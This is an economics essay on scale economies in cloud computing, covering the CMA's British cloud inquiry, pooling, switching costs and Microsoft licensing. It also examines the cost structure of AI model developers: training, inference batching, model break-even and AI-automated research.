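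Some of the advantage came from location. Electricity cost 3.6 cents per kilowatt-hour in Idaho, which has hydroelectric dams, compared with 10 cents in California and 18 cents in Hawaii. A provider can build in Idaho and serve customers in Los Angeles over the internet, while a Los Angeles hospital with servers in its basement pays the California price. This advantage doesn't depend on size, because a small cloud provider can move to Idaho as easily as a large one.

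Hamilton's figures also compare a cloud provider with a company that runs its own computers, not with another cloud provider. A challenger with 50,000 servers would have had every advantage in the table. Armbrust and colleagues put the cost of building and launching such a center at around $100 million, which is a lot for a hospital but not for a large technology company.

### Sharing spare capacity

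A large provider also needs less spare capacity, because its customers aren't all busy at the same moment. Suppose each customer needs one server on average, with a standard deviation of one server, and one customer's busy periods have nothing to do with another's. A rush at one company then often coincides with a lull at another, so the standard deviation of their combined demand grows only with the square root of the number of customers. A provider that wants to run out very rarely might keep enough servers for three standard deviations above the average. With n customers, that gives:

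Servers needed = n + 3√n

| Customers | Servers needed | Servers per customer | Average share of servers in use |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 4 | 25% |
| 100 | 130 | 1.3 | 77% |
| 10,000 | 10,300 | 1.03 | 97% |
| 1 million | 1,003,000 | 1.003 | 99.7% |

If a server costs $1,000 a year, growing from one customer to 100 saves a provider $2,700 per customer a year. Growing from 100 to 10,000 saves another $270, and growing from 10,000 to a million saves $27. Most of the savings therefore come early. A provider with 10,000 customers pays 2.7% more per customer than one with a million, and cheaper electricity could make up the difference.

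Customers are often busy at the same time, since shops have their rush in December and offices open at nine. If their demands are slightly correlated, at 0.1, a provider needs about 2 servers per customer with 100 customers and 1.95 with either 10,000 or a million. Beyond the first hundred or so, adding more of the same kind of customer hardly reduces the number of servers needed for each. The number falls further if the provider adds different kinds of customers, such as firms in other time zones or laboratories willing to run their calculations at night. A worldwide provider probably has a more varied set of customers than a national one, which is an advantage of size, though a small provider can also look for customers who are busy at odd hours.

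Pooling also lets a provider charge more per hour than a server costs to own. Armbrust and colleagues argue that a company should divide the cost of its own servers by the share of time it uses them. A server that costs 5 cents an hour to own but works a quarter of the time costs 20 cents per useful hour. In 2009, AWS charged 10 cents an hour for a basic virtual server (part of a physical machine), so renting would halve the company's bill. Renting would cost more than owning if the company kept its own server busy more than half the time.

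### How much can automated labor explain?

Hamilton's table shows software replacing people in server administration. One administrator looks after 1,000 servers in a very large center, compared with 140 in a smaller one. If an administrator costs $100,000 a year, the larger center spends $100 a year per server on administration instead of about $714, a saving of about $614.

The labor saving was worth about 9% of a server's sales if the machine held eight virtual servers and customers rented all of them all year. At 10 cents an hour, each virtual server brought in $876 a year, or about $7,000 for the whole machine. Pooling saves much more in the earlier example, because sharing among 100 customers cuts the number of machines by two-thirds.

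Labor savings also stop giving the largest firms an advantage once every serious provider has them. Raising the ratio from 1,000 servers per administrator to 10,000 saves at most another $90 a server. Larger firms still benefit from spreading the fixed cost of the engineers who write the automation over more servers. If 100 engineers cost $25 million a year, that is $500 a server for a provider with 50,000 servers and $25 for one with a million. The smaller provider can reduce this disadvantage by buying tools or using published ones, as other businesses do.

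Automation therefore helps to explain why cloud providers have an advantage over companies' own server rooms, but it does little to explain why some providers are larger than others. Google is a leading expert in running services with few people, yet it is a distant third in the British cloud market.

### What would it cost to catch up today?

Profit margins give a rough idea of the current gap between large and small providers. *Appendix E*, the profitability analysis in the CMA's British cloud inquiry, compares gross margins, the share of sales left after direct costs such as servers and electricity. Microsoft's cloud business had a gross margin of 71% in the 2024 financial year. The CMA estimated 40% for the public cloud of OVHcloud, a much smaller French provider.

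OVHcloud spent 60 cents of each dollar of sales on direct costs, and Microsoft spent 29 cents. If the two sold the same services at the same prices, Microsoft's costs would be about half of OVHcloud's. But Microsoft's figure covers a wider range of products, and if Microsoft charges more for a similar service, part of the gap comes from higher prices. OVHcloud's margin also moved between 25% and 52% in five years. The twofold difference is therefore best treated as an upper limit. It is well below the five- to sevenfold gap of 2006, which was not a comparison between cloud providers.

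Charles River Associates' *Economic response to the CMA's Competitive Landscape Working Paper* (2024), which the consultancy wrote for AWS, argues that scale economies in cloud computing are limited or absent. Each new data center needs its own rent, staff training and maintenance, so those costs grow in step with the business. Security and network management costs may grow even faster, because a larger system is harder to monitor and more exposed to outages. A newcomer can also rent space in someone else's data center instead of building its own. The paper cites an online calculator from a data center company, according to which renting space costs 34% as much as owning over three years and 61% as much over ten.

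Renting data center space does lower the risk of entry, because a provider that fails can stop paying rent, whereas the cost of building is sunk. But the same calculator shows that renting's advantage shrinks over time, so a provider that plans to stay has reason to build. A new entrant also still has to fill the rented space with servers, and Charles River Associates' estimate that entry costs are moderate leaves out data centers.

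Cloud computing requires a lot of capital. According to the CMA, AWS made an operating profit of $40 billion in 2024, which was 37% of its sales and, on one measure, 30% of the capital it employed. This implies sales of about $108 billion and capital of about $133 billion. A challenger that needed as much capital per dollar of sales would have to invest about $13 billion to reach a tenth of AWS's sales, and much of that would be a sunk cost.

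The profits of AWS, the largest cloud firm, don't suggest that complexity is raising its costs. Its operating margin stayed between 25% and 30% from 2017 to 2023, then rose to 37% in 2024, whereas rising complexity costs should have lowered it. The increase is only weak evidence that unit costs are still falling, because higher prices or longer accounting lives for servers can also raise a margin.

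Large providers have a clearer advantage in software than in hardware. Customers want databases, security tools and many other services from the same provider, and the CMA found that the broad portfolios of Microsoft, AWS and Google probably make entry harder. Suppose customers expect 100 services and each costs $20 million a year to develop and maintain. The total of $2 billion a year is less than 2% of AWS's 2024 sales but twice the sales of a provider that takes in $1 billion. Unlike the saving from pooling, the saving from spreading this cost over more sales keeps growing as long as the provider does.

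A firm can avoid the cost of building a full range of cloud services by offering only one. Charles River Associates cites Wasabi, which sells only storage and supports programs written for Amazon's storage service, and content delivery companies such as Cloudflare and Akamai. These specialists compete for parts of the market, but the CMA judged that independent software firms put only limited pressure on the large infrastructure providers because their software needs someone's servers to run on. HiveMQ, one of the rivals Charles River Associates lists, also markets its product for use on AWS.

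Catching up in cloud computing has been expensive even for Google, which had money, skill and data centers around the world for its search engine when it began selling cloud services in 2008. Its cloud business lost 74 cents for every dollar of sales in 2018 and 43 cents in 2020, and it lost about $12 billion in total from 2020 to 2022. It made its first annual profit in 2023, helped by spreading the cost of each server over six years instead of four, and its operating margin reached 14% in 2024. Google chose to grow quickly, so a more cautious entrant might have lost less, but it would also have stayed smaller.

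### What the British investigation found

The CMA found in its final decision of July 2025 that British customers spent £10.5 billion on cloud services in 2024 and that spending had grown by nearly 30% a year since 2020. Microsoft and AWS were both far ahead of Google in infrastructure, meaning rented servers, storage and networks. The CMA treats platform services, the ready-made tools for building applications, as a separate market. Microsoft had 20% to 30% of it, AWS 10% to 20% and Google 5% to 10%.

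Since 2020, Microsoft's share of infrastructure had grown and AWS's had fallen, while Google's had grown from a low base in both markets. *Tomorrow's outlook cloudy with a chance of savings* (2025), by the law firm Lewis Silkin, reports that the CMA's provisional findings in January 2025 put AWS's share of infrastructure at 40% to 50%. Comparing that figure with the final 30% to 40% could exaggerate the fall, since the two may not measure the same thing.

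High profits were the clearest sign of market power. The CMA estimated the cost of capital for a large cloud business at 10% to 14% a year. On the measure that valued AWS's capital at about $133 billion, its return was between 28% and 37% in every year from 2020 to 2024. At 14%, AWS needed to earn about $19 billion in 2024 to cover that cost, and it earned $40 billion. Microsoft's public cloud, Azure, returned more than 20% in each of the last three years the CMA examined, and the Microsoft division that includes Azure returned more than 45% in every year from 2018 to 2024.

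Such estimates depend on how one values a firm's capital, so the CMA tried several methods. The least favorable, which counted all of AWS's assets and deducted no debts to suppliers, still gave a return of 23% to 29%. AWS also objected that its shares are riskier than the average of Amazon's and Microsoft's, which the CMA had used. A calculation specific to AWS raised the top of the range for the cost of capital only from 13.9% to 14.6%.

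Evans and Schmalensee argue that high profits reward risk. This fits AWS's early years, since nobody knew in 2006 whether companies would rent computers over the internet. But AWS has earned returns above its cost of capital since 2015. About a decade of high profits, in a market where spending grows by nearly a third each year, should have attracted more large rivals than it did.

The International Center for Law and Economics, an American research organization, warned the CMA against reading too much into concentration. It cited work by the economist Sharat Ganapati, who found that rising concentration in American industries outside manufacturing between 1972 and 2012 probably came from innovation or economies of scale. That is a fair objection to using market shares alone, but the CMA also relied on profits and switching. The CMA's evidence that customers pay too much was indirect. Some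 cloud prices had risen, others had fallen, and customers praised the quality. The CMA calculated that prices 5% above a competitive level would cost British customers about £500 million a year, but the 5% was an illustration, not an estimate.

The CMA also cleared some practices that smaller rivals had complained about. It found that free credits for new customers were not currently causing harm, but thought they could if the credits grew. It also found no current harm from discounts for customers who commit to spending a certain amount, because rivals could profitably match them.

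### Why do so few customers leave?

Fewer than 1% of cloud customers change provider each year, partly because of egress fees, which providers charge for moving data out of their clouds. In 2009 AWS charged 10 to 15 cents to move a gigabyte in or out and 12 to 15 cents to store one for a month, according to Armbrust and colleagues. A company with 100,000 gigabytes would therefore have paid at least $10,000 to move it all out, about as much as a month of storage. That fee would deter few customers from leaving for good, but it matters more if storage gets cheaper and the fee does not. If storage cost 2 cents per gigabyte a month, the same transfer would cost as much as five months of storage.

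The fee is a bigger obstacle to using two clouds at once, known as multi-cloud. If a program in one cloud reads all 100,000 gigabytes from another every month, the company pays the $10,000 each time. The CMA found that egress fees matter most for small customers and for those with a lot of stored data.

Technical differences between providers are probably a stronger barrier to switching. Each provider's services have their own features and commands, so a program that relies on one provider's database may need rewriting to work with another's. Staff who know one cloud also have to learn the new one. Data takes longer to travel between two providers' data centers than within one, which slows any program that uses both.

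How hard it is for a customer to leave a cloud provider depends on which services it buys. Armbrust and colleagues explain that AWS's basic virtual servers behaved much like ordinary computers, and the customer controlled nearly all the software on them. Google's App Engine automated more of the work, including adding capacity when traffic rose, but programs had to follow a fixed structure and use Google's own storage system. Platform services are often hard to leave because their convenience depends on requirements like these. As early as 2009, Armbrust and colleagues ranked data lock-in second among ten obstacles to the growth of cloud computing and proposed common standards as the solution.

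Suppose a company pays its cloud provider $1 million a year, and switching would cost $400,000 in rewriting software, retraining staff and running both systems during the move. If the company plans five years ahead, switching costs it $80,000 a year, so its provider can charge up to 8% more than an equally good rival without losing its business.

Charles River Associates answer that switching costs look small once a customer spreads them over several years, and that a rival can offer to pay them. In the example, a rival that keeps 30 cents of each dollar of sales could pay the whole $400,000 and recover it in 16 months. A provider with plenty of cash can do this for its most promising targets, but a small one can't do it for many customers at once. Neither can remove the customer's fear that a vital system will break during the move.

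Their main objection is that many customers stay because they are satisfied. They cite a 2022 survey by the cloud provider DigitalOcean, in which half of the businesses had changed provider and 77% of those that hadn't were satisfied with their current one. In a 2021 survey by the analyst firm 451 Research, 48% of organizations had moved at least one workload (a program or task that runs on the cloud) away from one of the largest cloud providers within a year.

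These figures are consistent with the CMA's 1%. The CMA counted customers that change provider in a given year, while the DigitalOcean survey counted any change since a business began, and 451 Research counted moving a single program out of perhaps hundreds. Satisfaction is also a weaker explanation for low switching when the provider earns twice its cost of capital. Customers may be content with the service and still pay more than they would if leaving were easy.

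Charles River Associates also argue that a company's own computers remain a serious alternative. In the 451 Research survey, 65% of organizations that had moved work away from the largest clouds had taken it back to their own machines. But that figure covers only organizations that had already left, while a provider's ability to raise prices depends on how much business would leave in response. A firm with a gross margin of 71% gains from raising its price by 5% unless it loses more than 6.6% of its sales, and a survey without questions about prices can't show whether the loss would be that large.

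### Do customers use several clouds at once?

A customer with two cloud providers can move work between them, or threaten to, without leaving either. The CMA's working paper of May 2024 described this practice, known as multi-cloud, as limited. Charles River Associates describes it as widespread, and objected that the CMA had counted only customers who used more than one of AWS, Microsoft and Google, which left out customers whose second provider was smaller.

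For its final analysis, the CMA matched the three firms' customer lists by name and dropped anyone who spent less than $1,000 a year with a provider (*Appendix I*). It then assumed that half of other providers' customers used a second cloud, which it considered a generous assumption.

| Customers in 2023 | Result |
|---|---|
| Share that used two or more clouds | 7.5% |
| Share of all spending that came from those customers | 40.8% |
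| Share of those spending under $10,000 a year that used several clouds | about 2% |
| Share of those spending over $20 million a year that used several clouds | 50% to 60% |
| Typical division of spending between two clouds | 80% and 20% |

Few customers use more than one cloud provider, but those that do account for a large share of spending. They typically keep four-fifths of their spending with one provider, and those spending over $20 million a year keep about 85% there. If multi-cloud customers account for 40.8% of all cloud spending and place 15% to 20% of theirs with a second provider, only 6% to 8% of the total goes to second providers.

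The matching misses a multi-cloud customer that appears under different names on two lists. It also counts a company as multi-cloud when two subsidiaries use separate clouds that never exchange data, even if neither subsidiary can move to another cloud. The CMA asked readers to rely on the general size of the numbers and not on the decimals.

A second cloud provider can still restrain prices if it can compete for new work. In a market growing by nearly 30% a year, almost a quarter of each year's spending is new, and a provider that raised its prices could lose that new business even if no customer moved an existing program. Charles River Associates are right that firms compete for workloads as well as for whole customers. The CMA answered that most customers don't put cloud purchases out to tender, possibly because they see their present provider as the only realistic choice.

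### How Microsoft's licenses favor its own cloud

Many companies run their business on Microsoft's software, including Windows Server and the SQL Server database. They can rent these programs on Microsoft's Azure or on a rival cloud, but Microsoft sets the terms either way.

Suppose a company needs a Microsoft database and a server that costs any cloud provider $60 a month to supply. Microsoft charges its own cloud customers $30 for the database and charges AWS $40 for the right to supply it. Azure can offer the package at $90, but AWS can't go below $100 without a loss. To match Azure's price without a loss, AWS would have to cut its server cost to $50, a sixth less than Microsoft's.

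The UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) found that AWS and Google could pay Microsoft more for some products than Microsoft charged some of its own cloud customers. Microsoft doesn't license other products to AWS and Google, and customers usually can't use licenses they already own on those clouds. Customers used certain Microsoft products far more on Azure than on AWS or Google's cloud. Some of them may simply prefer to buy everything from one firm, but the CMA thought the difference was too large for that to be the only reason.

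This advantage comes from Microsoft's market power over business software, which it can use to win cloud customers, rather than from running a cloud cheaply or well. In 2009, Armbrust and colleagues had already listed defending an existing software business as a reason to enter the cloud, with Azure as their example. In 2026 the CMA's board put off the cloud investigations that the inquiry had recommended, as the law firm Macfarlanes reports in *CMA decision to shelve cloud services SMS investigations raises questions*. It planned an investigation into Microsoft's business software instead.

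### Why did AWS lose share while Microsoft gained?

AWS, the largest provider, lost share in Britain and the European Economic Area between 2020 and 2024. If the largest provider always had the lowest costs, and costs decided the market, its lead should have grown. Scale still matters, but Microsoft was also large enough to get nearly all the hardware savings.

The fall in AWS's share also counts against strong network effects. In the messaging example, a leader's gains lead to further gains until the market tips, whereas AWS lost share while its rivals grew. A company gains little when a stranger rents a server from the same provider, and the CMA's summary of its decision lists no network effects among the barriers to entry. There is probably a mild indirect effect, since a popular cloud has more engineers who know it and more software firms that write for it, but it has not been enough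 to prevent the fall.

Switching costs fit the pattern better. They keep existing customers with their provider while new customers choose freely, so shares change slowly and mostly through growth. They also help explain how AWS could lose share while still earning returns far above its cost of capital. They can't explain why new business went to Microsoft, because they help all providers alike to keep existing customers.

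Microsoft's license terms help explain why some customers chose its cloud, but they can't fully explain the changes in market share, because Google gained share in the same years while facing the same terms as AWS. Microsoft also had long relationships with business customers, which would have helped it sell cloud services whatever the license terms. The CMA's evidence shows that licensing moved some customers, but not how much market share Microsoft gained as a result.

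Synergy Research Group's *Cloud Market Share Trends* puts Amazon's worldwide share of the cloud market at a little over 32% in 2021. *Cloud Market Share Q3* (Haranas, 2026) gives Synergy's most recent figures.

| Provider | Share, third quarter of 2025 | Share, third quarter of 2026 | Quarterly revenue, 2025 and 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AWS | 29% | 26% | $33 billion, then $46 billion |
| Microsoft | 20% | 19% | $22.4 billion, then $33.2 billion |
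| Google | 13% | 16% | $15.2 billion, then $30.7 billion |

Microsoft also lost a point of market share, so its gains in Europe up to 2024 have not continued worldwide. Google, the smallest of the three, added more revenue than either of the others. This counts against any theory in which the biggest firm's advantages compound. It also weakens the case that licensing decides the market, although customers were buying different things in the two periods. Synergy Research Group's *GenAI Helps Drive Quarterly Cloud Revenues to $119 Billion* attributes the recent changes mainly to generative AI, and a firm renting chips for AI needs Windows licenses less than an office does. The CMA had concluded in 2025 that AI had not yet materially changed competition in cloud services.

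Smaller providers' fast growth, which Charles River Associates cites as proof that scale matters little, also needs careful interpretation because these providers start with low sales. A provider that doubles its sales from $10 million adds $10 million, while AWS added $13 billion to a single quarter's sales by growing 39%.

The ranking of cloud providers has changed more than the market's concentration. According to heise online's *Cloud Market* (2025), the three leaders held 61% of the world market in 2023, 62% in 2024 and 63% in the third quarter of 2025. A year later they held about 61%, even though new AI specialists had entered the top ten. The market doubled over the two years to late 2026. In Sutton's basic model, where firms pay a fixed cost to enter, doubling the market makes room for about 40% more firms, which would have cut the top three's share from 62% to about 44%.

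Two years is too short for entrants to build everything they need, so some of that fall may still happen. But the leaders' spending has risen with the market, as in Sutton's model, where firms choose how much to sink into quality. The CMA noted that this investment benefits customers but may also deter rivals, because each new service or data center adds to what a challenger has to match.

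## How do the costs of AI models differ from those of other software?

An ordinary program costs a lot to write but almost nothing to supply to one more user. An AI model costs far more to create, and its developer also pays for chips every time someone uses it. Some of the cloud leaders' largest customers are companies that develop AI models. Anthropic, for example, runs its Claude models on chips in data centers that belong to Amazon, Google and Microsoft, among others.

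### Research, training and inference

Research means finding ways to improve the next model, largely by running trial versions on many chips. Training produces the model by adjusting billions of numbers, called parameters or weights, until the model predicts text well. Inference is running the finished model to answer requests.

Research and training are fixed costs, since they are the same whether a thousand people use the model or a billion. They are also sunk, because a developer can't get its money back for computing time it has already used. Korinek and Vipra (*Concentrating Intelligence*, 2024) also count fine-tuning, which adapts a finished model to a particular use such as answering medical questions, as a smaller fixed cost. They warn that published training costs usually cover only the final run. For example, the estimate of $130 million for Google's Gemini Ultra in 2023 leaves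 out the earlier trial runs.

Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks trends in AI, has broken down the spending of three developers, counting computing for research and training as one category.

| Company and period | Revenue | Computing for research and training | Computing for inference | Research and training computing per $1 of revenue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 2025 | $4.5 billion | $4.1 billion | $2.7 billion | $0.91 |
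| MiniMax, first nine months of 2025 | $53 million | $142 million | $38 million | $2.68 |
| Z.ai, first half of 2025 | $27 million | $183 million | $9 million | $6.78 |

The Chinese developers MiniMax and Z.ai published detailed accounts when they went public in January 2026. Anthropic's figures come from press reports and are less certain. Anthropic spent 29 times as much as MiniMax on research and training, but its revenue was 85 times as large, so it spread that cost over far more sales.

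Anthropic has published newer figures in its *Form S-1* (2026), the document an American company files before selling shares to the public. In the first half of 2026, revenue was $16.28 billion and serving customers cost $2.4 billion (Kahn, 2026, *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*). The whole computing bill was $8.9 billion (Downing, 2026, *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*). That leaves at most $6.5 billion for research and training, or 40 cents per dollar of revenue.

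Parekh (2026) reports in *AI* that Anthropic spent $2.51 on computing for each dollar of revenue in early 2025 and 48 cents in the second quarter of 2026. Over that period, its revenue grew about 31-fold while its computing costs grew about sixfold. Anthropic made an operating profit of $974 million in the second quarter of 2026, its first in the six quarters that the filing covers.

### Why inference costs money, and why size makes it cheaper

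An AI model writes its answer one token (a short word or part of one) at a time, and chips have to calculate with the model's parameters for every token. Opening a spreadsheet program a thousand times costs its maker no more than opening it once, but producing a thousand answers with an AI model costs about a thousand times as much as producing one. In late 2024 OpenAI charged $10 for a million tokens from GPT-4o, which Korinek and Vipra describe as probably close to the cost of producing them.

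Developers lower the cost of answering each request by batching, or processing many requests together. A chip spends much of its time fetching the model's parameters from memory. Once it has fetched some of them, it can use them for many requests almost as quickly as for one.

Suppose a chip costs $3.60 an hour, or a tenth of a cent a second. Each round of tokens takes 20 milliseconds for fetching the parameters, however many requests the chip is handling, plus 0.1 milliseconds for each request. With n requests at once, a round produces n tokens, which gives:

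Cost per million tokens = $20/n + $0.10

| Requests at once | Cost per million tokens | Tokens per second for each user |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $20.10 | 50 |
| 10 | $2.10 | 48 |
| 100 | $0.30 | 33 |
| 1,000 | $0.12 | 8 |

Like the average cost of a program, the formula spreads a fixed cost over users and adds a small marginal cost. But response time and memory limit how many requests a developer can run on a chip at once. An answer of 2,000 tokens takes a minute with 100 requests on the chip and four minutes with 1,000, and few people will wait that long. The chip also has to hold a record of every conversation it is working on. If it has 40 gigabytes to spare and each conversation needs 0.4 gigabytes, it can handle 100 at once. If users load long documents and each conversation needs 2 gigabytes, only 20 fit, and the cost per million tokens rises from 30 cents to $1.10. This is why a new index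 of inference hardware, listed in Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, takes account of memory and the links between chips as well as calculating speed.

A developer needs steady traffic to keep its chips full. If each request takes 20 seconds, keeping 100 requests on a chip requires five new ones a second, or about 430,000 a day. A firm with a hundredth of that traffic would handle about one request at a time and pay close to $20 per million tokens. Once its chips are full, a developer gains no further savings from batching, much as a factory's savings stop growing once its largest machines are busy. A developer with a thousand full chips has no lower cost per token than one with ten, since growing further means adding more chips. The largest models need many linked chips to run at all, so filling one set takes more traffic than in this example, but still far less than a leading developer has.

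Small firms can get the same saving by using a shared model. A company that hosts one model for hundreds of small customers can combine their requests on the same chips, while a firm that runs its own large model has to fill the chips with its own requests.

Larger companies have a more lasting advantage in improving the software that runs the model. A 10% cut in serving costs would have saved Anthropic $240 million in the first half of 2026. It would have saved Z.ai less than $1 million in the first half of 2025, too little to pay for many engineers.

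Anthropic's cost of serving customers fell from more than 80 cents per dollar of revenue in the first half of 2025 to about 15 cents a year later. The 2025 figure is inferred from the increase that Kahn reports, which implies a cost of about $1 billion for that half-year. Running chips closer to capacity may explain part of the fall, but so may better chips, more efficient models and customers moving to products that earn more per token. Anthropic's accounts don't separate these causes.

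Growth can also raise costs for AI developers, who can run out of chips, whereas other software can be copied without limit. In the third quarter of 2026, Anthropic's revenue grew by about 45%, to $17 billion, while its computing costs grew by more than 75%, to nearly $10 billion. According to Sacra, a firm that researches private companies, Anthropic attributed its lower margin mainly to $5 billion of expensive short-term computing. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) estimated in June that the number of tokens the world could serve was growing three- to fourfold a year, while demand was growing about tenfold.

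### How much must a model sell before a better one replaces it?

Sevilla, Petrovic and Ho (2026), in *Can AI companies become profitable?*, estimated what OpenAI earned while GPT-5 was its main model, from August to December 2025. Sales of all its products came to about $6 billion in those four months and inference cost about $4 billion, which left $2 billion, a third of sales, to pay for development. OpenAI had spent about $5 billion on research and development in the four months before the launch. To recover that, it needed:

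Break-even sales = development cost ÷ share of sales left after inference = $5 billion ÷ 1/3 = $15 billion

At $1.5 billion a month, GPT-5 would have taken ten months to reach $15 billion in sales. OpenAI replaced it with GPT-5.2 after four months, when sales were less than half of that. Google's Gemini 3 Pro had arguably overtaken the original GPT-5 within three months.

The result depends heavily on the cost of inference. Nearly half of OpenAI's inference spending in 2025 was for people who used its products for free. If OpenAI counted that spending as advertising instead of a cost of sales, it would have about two-thirds of its revenue left after inference. Anthropic had about 85% left in the first half of 2026.

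| Share of sales left after inference | Sales needed to recover $5 billion | Time needed at $1.5 billion a month |
|---|---|---|
| One-third (GPT-5) | $15 billion | 10 months |
| Two-thirds (GPT-5 without free users) | $7.5 billion | 5 months |
| 85% (Anthropic, first half of 2026) | $5.9 billion | about 4 months |

With Anthropic's serving costs, GPT-5 would have just about paid for its development in the time it had. It would still not have covered marketing, administration and staff outside research, which Sevilla and colleagues estimate cost about $1.7 billion over the period.

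Attributing research costs to GPT-5 is partly arbitrary. Some of the $5 billion will also have helped later models, and GPT-5 benefited from earlier work that the estimate leaves out. OpenAI's audited accounts avoid this problem because they cover the whole company. They also show a large loss. Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up* reports that OpenAI had revenue of $13.07 billion and costs of $34 billion in 2025.

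A company can lose money every year even if each of its models pays for itself. Dubach, in *AI Models as Standalone P&Ls*, discusses an argument for this by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. Suppose a model costs $1 billion to develop and earns $2 billion the next year, while the company spends $10 billion on its successor. The company reports an $8 billion loss that year, although the model earned twice what it cost. The losses disappear once spending stops growing so fast. Dubach objects that the model may never earn the second billion if a free model catches up within six months.

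### Korinek and Vipra's argument for concentration

Korinek and Vipra expect the costs of AI models to favor a few large developers, because the fixed costs are high and serving another customer is relatively cheap. They also point to economies of scope, the savings from using the same asset for different products. One model can correct prose, plan holidays, check code and give health advice, and each use helps pay for the same training.

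Economies of scope also remove the protection that specialized software firms get from serving different trades. Better reasoning in a general model can improve its work on both dental records and ship design, so its developer spreads the investment over every trade. A specialist has to match that investment while serving only one trade, unless it builds its product on someone else's model.

Leading AI models are also becoming more expensive to develop. Korinek and Vipra cite estimates that the computing used for these models grew about fourfold a year over 15 years, and spending on it about threefold a year. Developers can predict roughly how much more computing will improve a model, which makes large investments less risky. As in Sutton's theory of sunk costs that firms choose, a growing market gives the leaders reason to spend more on quality, and newcomers have to match them. *Anthropic’s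 compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* traces the company's computing costs from $433 million in all of 2023 to nearly $10 billion in one quarter of 2026.

Revenue has recently grown even faster. Anthropic spent 91 cents per dollar of revenue on computing for research and training in 2025, and at most 40 cents in early 2026. If the share stayed that low, the market would have room for more developers of this size. It may not, because Anthropic has already committed to more than $895 billion of future spending, most of it on infrastructure, according to *Anthropic’s spending exposes AI’s profit problem* (Rubio-Licht, 2026).

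Korinek and Vipra predicted that rising fixed costs might lead to concentration, but they described the existing market as fiercely competitive. In September 2023, when they circulated a first draft, OpenAI's GPT-4 had a clear lead. Fourteen months later, 16 developers had models that scored higher than the original GPT-4 in a public ranking by users. The leading model beat the fourth-ranked one in only about 58% of comparisons. Elon Musk's xAI had reached the top three within 17 months of its founding. Korinek and Vipra thought that prices barely covered the cost of inference, much as when two sellers of identical programs undercut each other.

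### Cheap copies, free models and short lives

Catching up costs much less than leading. A follower knows which methods worked, can use newer chips, and can train its model on a stronger model's answers. *Catch up algorithmic progress might actually be 60 per year* suggests that the computing needed to match an existing model may fall about 60-fold a year. At that rate, matching a model that took $1 billion of computing would cost about $17 million after one year. The evidence is thin, because a few unusual models strongly affect the results and the sample leaves out proprietary models. But even a tenfold fall would cut the cost to $100 million.

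Open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, let a firm enter the market without training a model. Meta gave away its Llama models in this way. Korinek and Vipra explain that free models did not threaten Meta's main business, advertising, and that Meta had started too late to sell a leading model. Giving away an existing model is efficient because one user's copy does not stop anyone else from using it. It also means that the cost advantage of a natural monopoly no longer belongs to one firm. But someone still has to pay for the next model, and few companies have Meta's reasons to do so.

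Free and cheap models hold down the price of abilities that were new a year ago, but they haven't stopped the leading companies from growing. *An update on AI's most important number* (You and Bye, 2026) estimates that the combined annualized revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic rose from $30 billion to $105 billion in the first eight months of 2026. MiniMax and Z.ai, by contrast, each took in less in 2025 than they spent on research and training computing. Many customers evidently pay for the newest model rather than a slightly older, cheaper one.

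AI models have short lifetimes, so a leader cannot keep relying on income from an old one. GPT-5, for example, had about four months to earn back its cost. A newcomer that matches today's best model also has to do it again within months, so the money for one good model is not enough to stay in the market. Developers with a steady income or patient investors can fund this repeated spending.

### How much AI research has AI automated?

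Automating lending reduces a bank's cost per loan, whereas automating research would target an AI developer's largest fixed cost. It would make each new model cheaper to develop or let the developer finish it sooner, but batching requests only makes the current model cheaper to run.

Replacing human researchers with AI would save only a modest amount in wages. Staff made up 15% of MiniMax's expenses and 23% of Z.ai's in Epoch AI's breakdown, while computing for research and training made up 45% and 59%. AI systems doing research would need computing for their experiments just as people do, so most of the gain would have to come from working faster or choosing better experiments.

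In *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, Anthropic estimates that its model led 26% of the company's research and development work under human supervision in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February. Anthropic's own models supplied the ratings behind this estimate, which does not measure how much work the model did without people.

The figure also doesn't show whether research goes faster as a result. METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems, investigated this at Anthropic. Its staff spent eleven weeks there between August and October 2026, reviewed internal data on test scores, computing, staffing and AI use, and interviewed about 15 employees. According to *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026), Anthropic's models were improving on well-defined tasks at about twice the earlier pace, and METR tentatively guessed that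 AI accounted for about 80% of the speed-up.

The central measurement in Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) is an index that combines scores on many tests. From October 2025 the index rose 1.9 times as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable ways of analyzing the data gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. Including other developers' models lowered the estimate to 1.4. METR says this may be because earlier scores understated the abilities of Anthropic's models, or because Anthropic tunes its models to such tests less than its rivals do.

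Measuring AI's contribution is harder than measuring the speed-up. METR was confident that faster growth in training computing did not explain the speed-up. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, answers that a company whose researchers become more productive would also buy more computing for their experiments. Once he counts that computing, AI's share falls below half. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, by contrast, concludes that Anthropic had already crossed its own threshold for dramatic acceleration, roughly a doubling of the pace that is plausibly due to AI. In an amended securities filing on November 10, Anthropic said that it had met the threshold, based on its overall rate of progress and what it expects from future models, not on what it had observed from current models.

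### When would automated research give a lasting lead?

Suppose a leader's private research tools double its speed while a rival continues at the old pace. After a year, the leader has made two years' worth of progress and the rival has made one. If the rival gets equally good tools after six months, the leader's advantage stops growing at six months' worth of progress, which the rival can now cover in three months. The lead lasts only if the rival never gets the tools, or if the leader always has better tools that the rival lacks.

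A model that a company sells can help its rivals' researchers as well as its own, while a model it keeps private earns nothing. Methods are easier to hide. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) notes that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR found most informative, on the grounds that the information "could accelerate other AI developers". Anthropic evidently thinks it knows things about automated research that its rivals don't. Employees who change jobs can still take such knowledge with them.

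A developer also gets its own model at cost. If a researcher uses $1,000 of AI a day at list prices, a rival without a comparable model would have to pay $250,000 over 250 working days. If serving costs 15 cents per dollar of sales, as at Anthropic, the same use would cost the model's owner about $37,500. But this advantage shrinks when chips are scarce, because the chips researchers use could otherwise serve paying customers.

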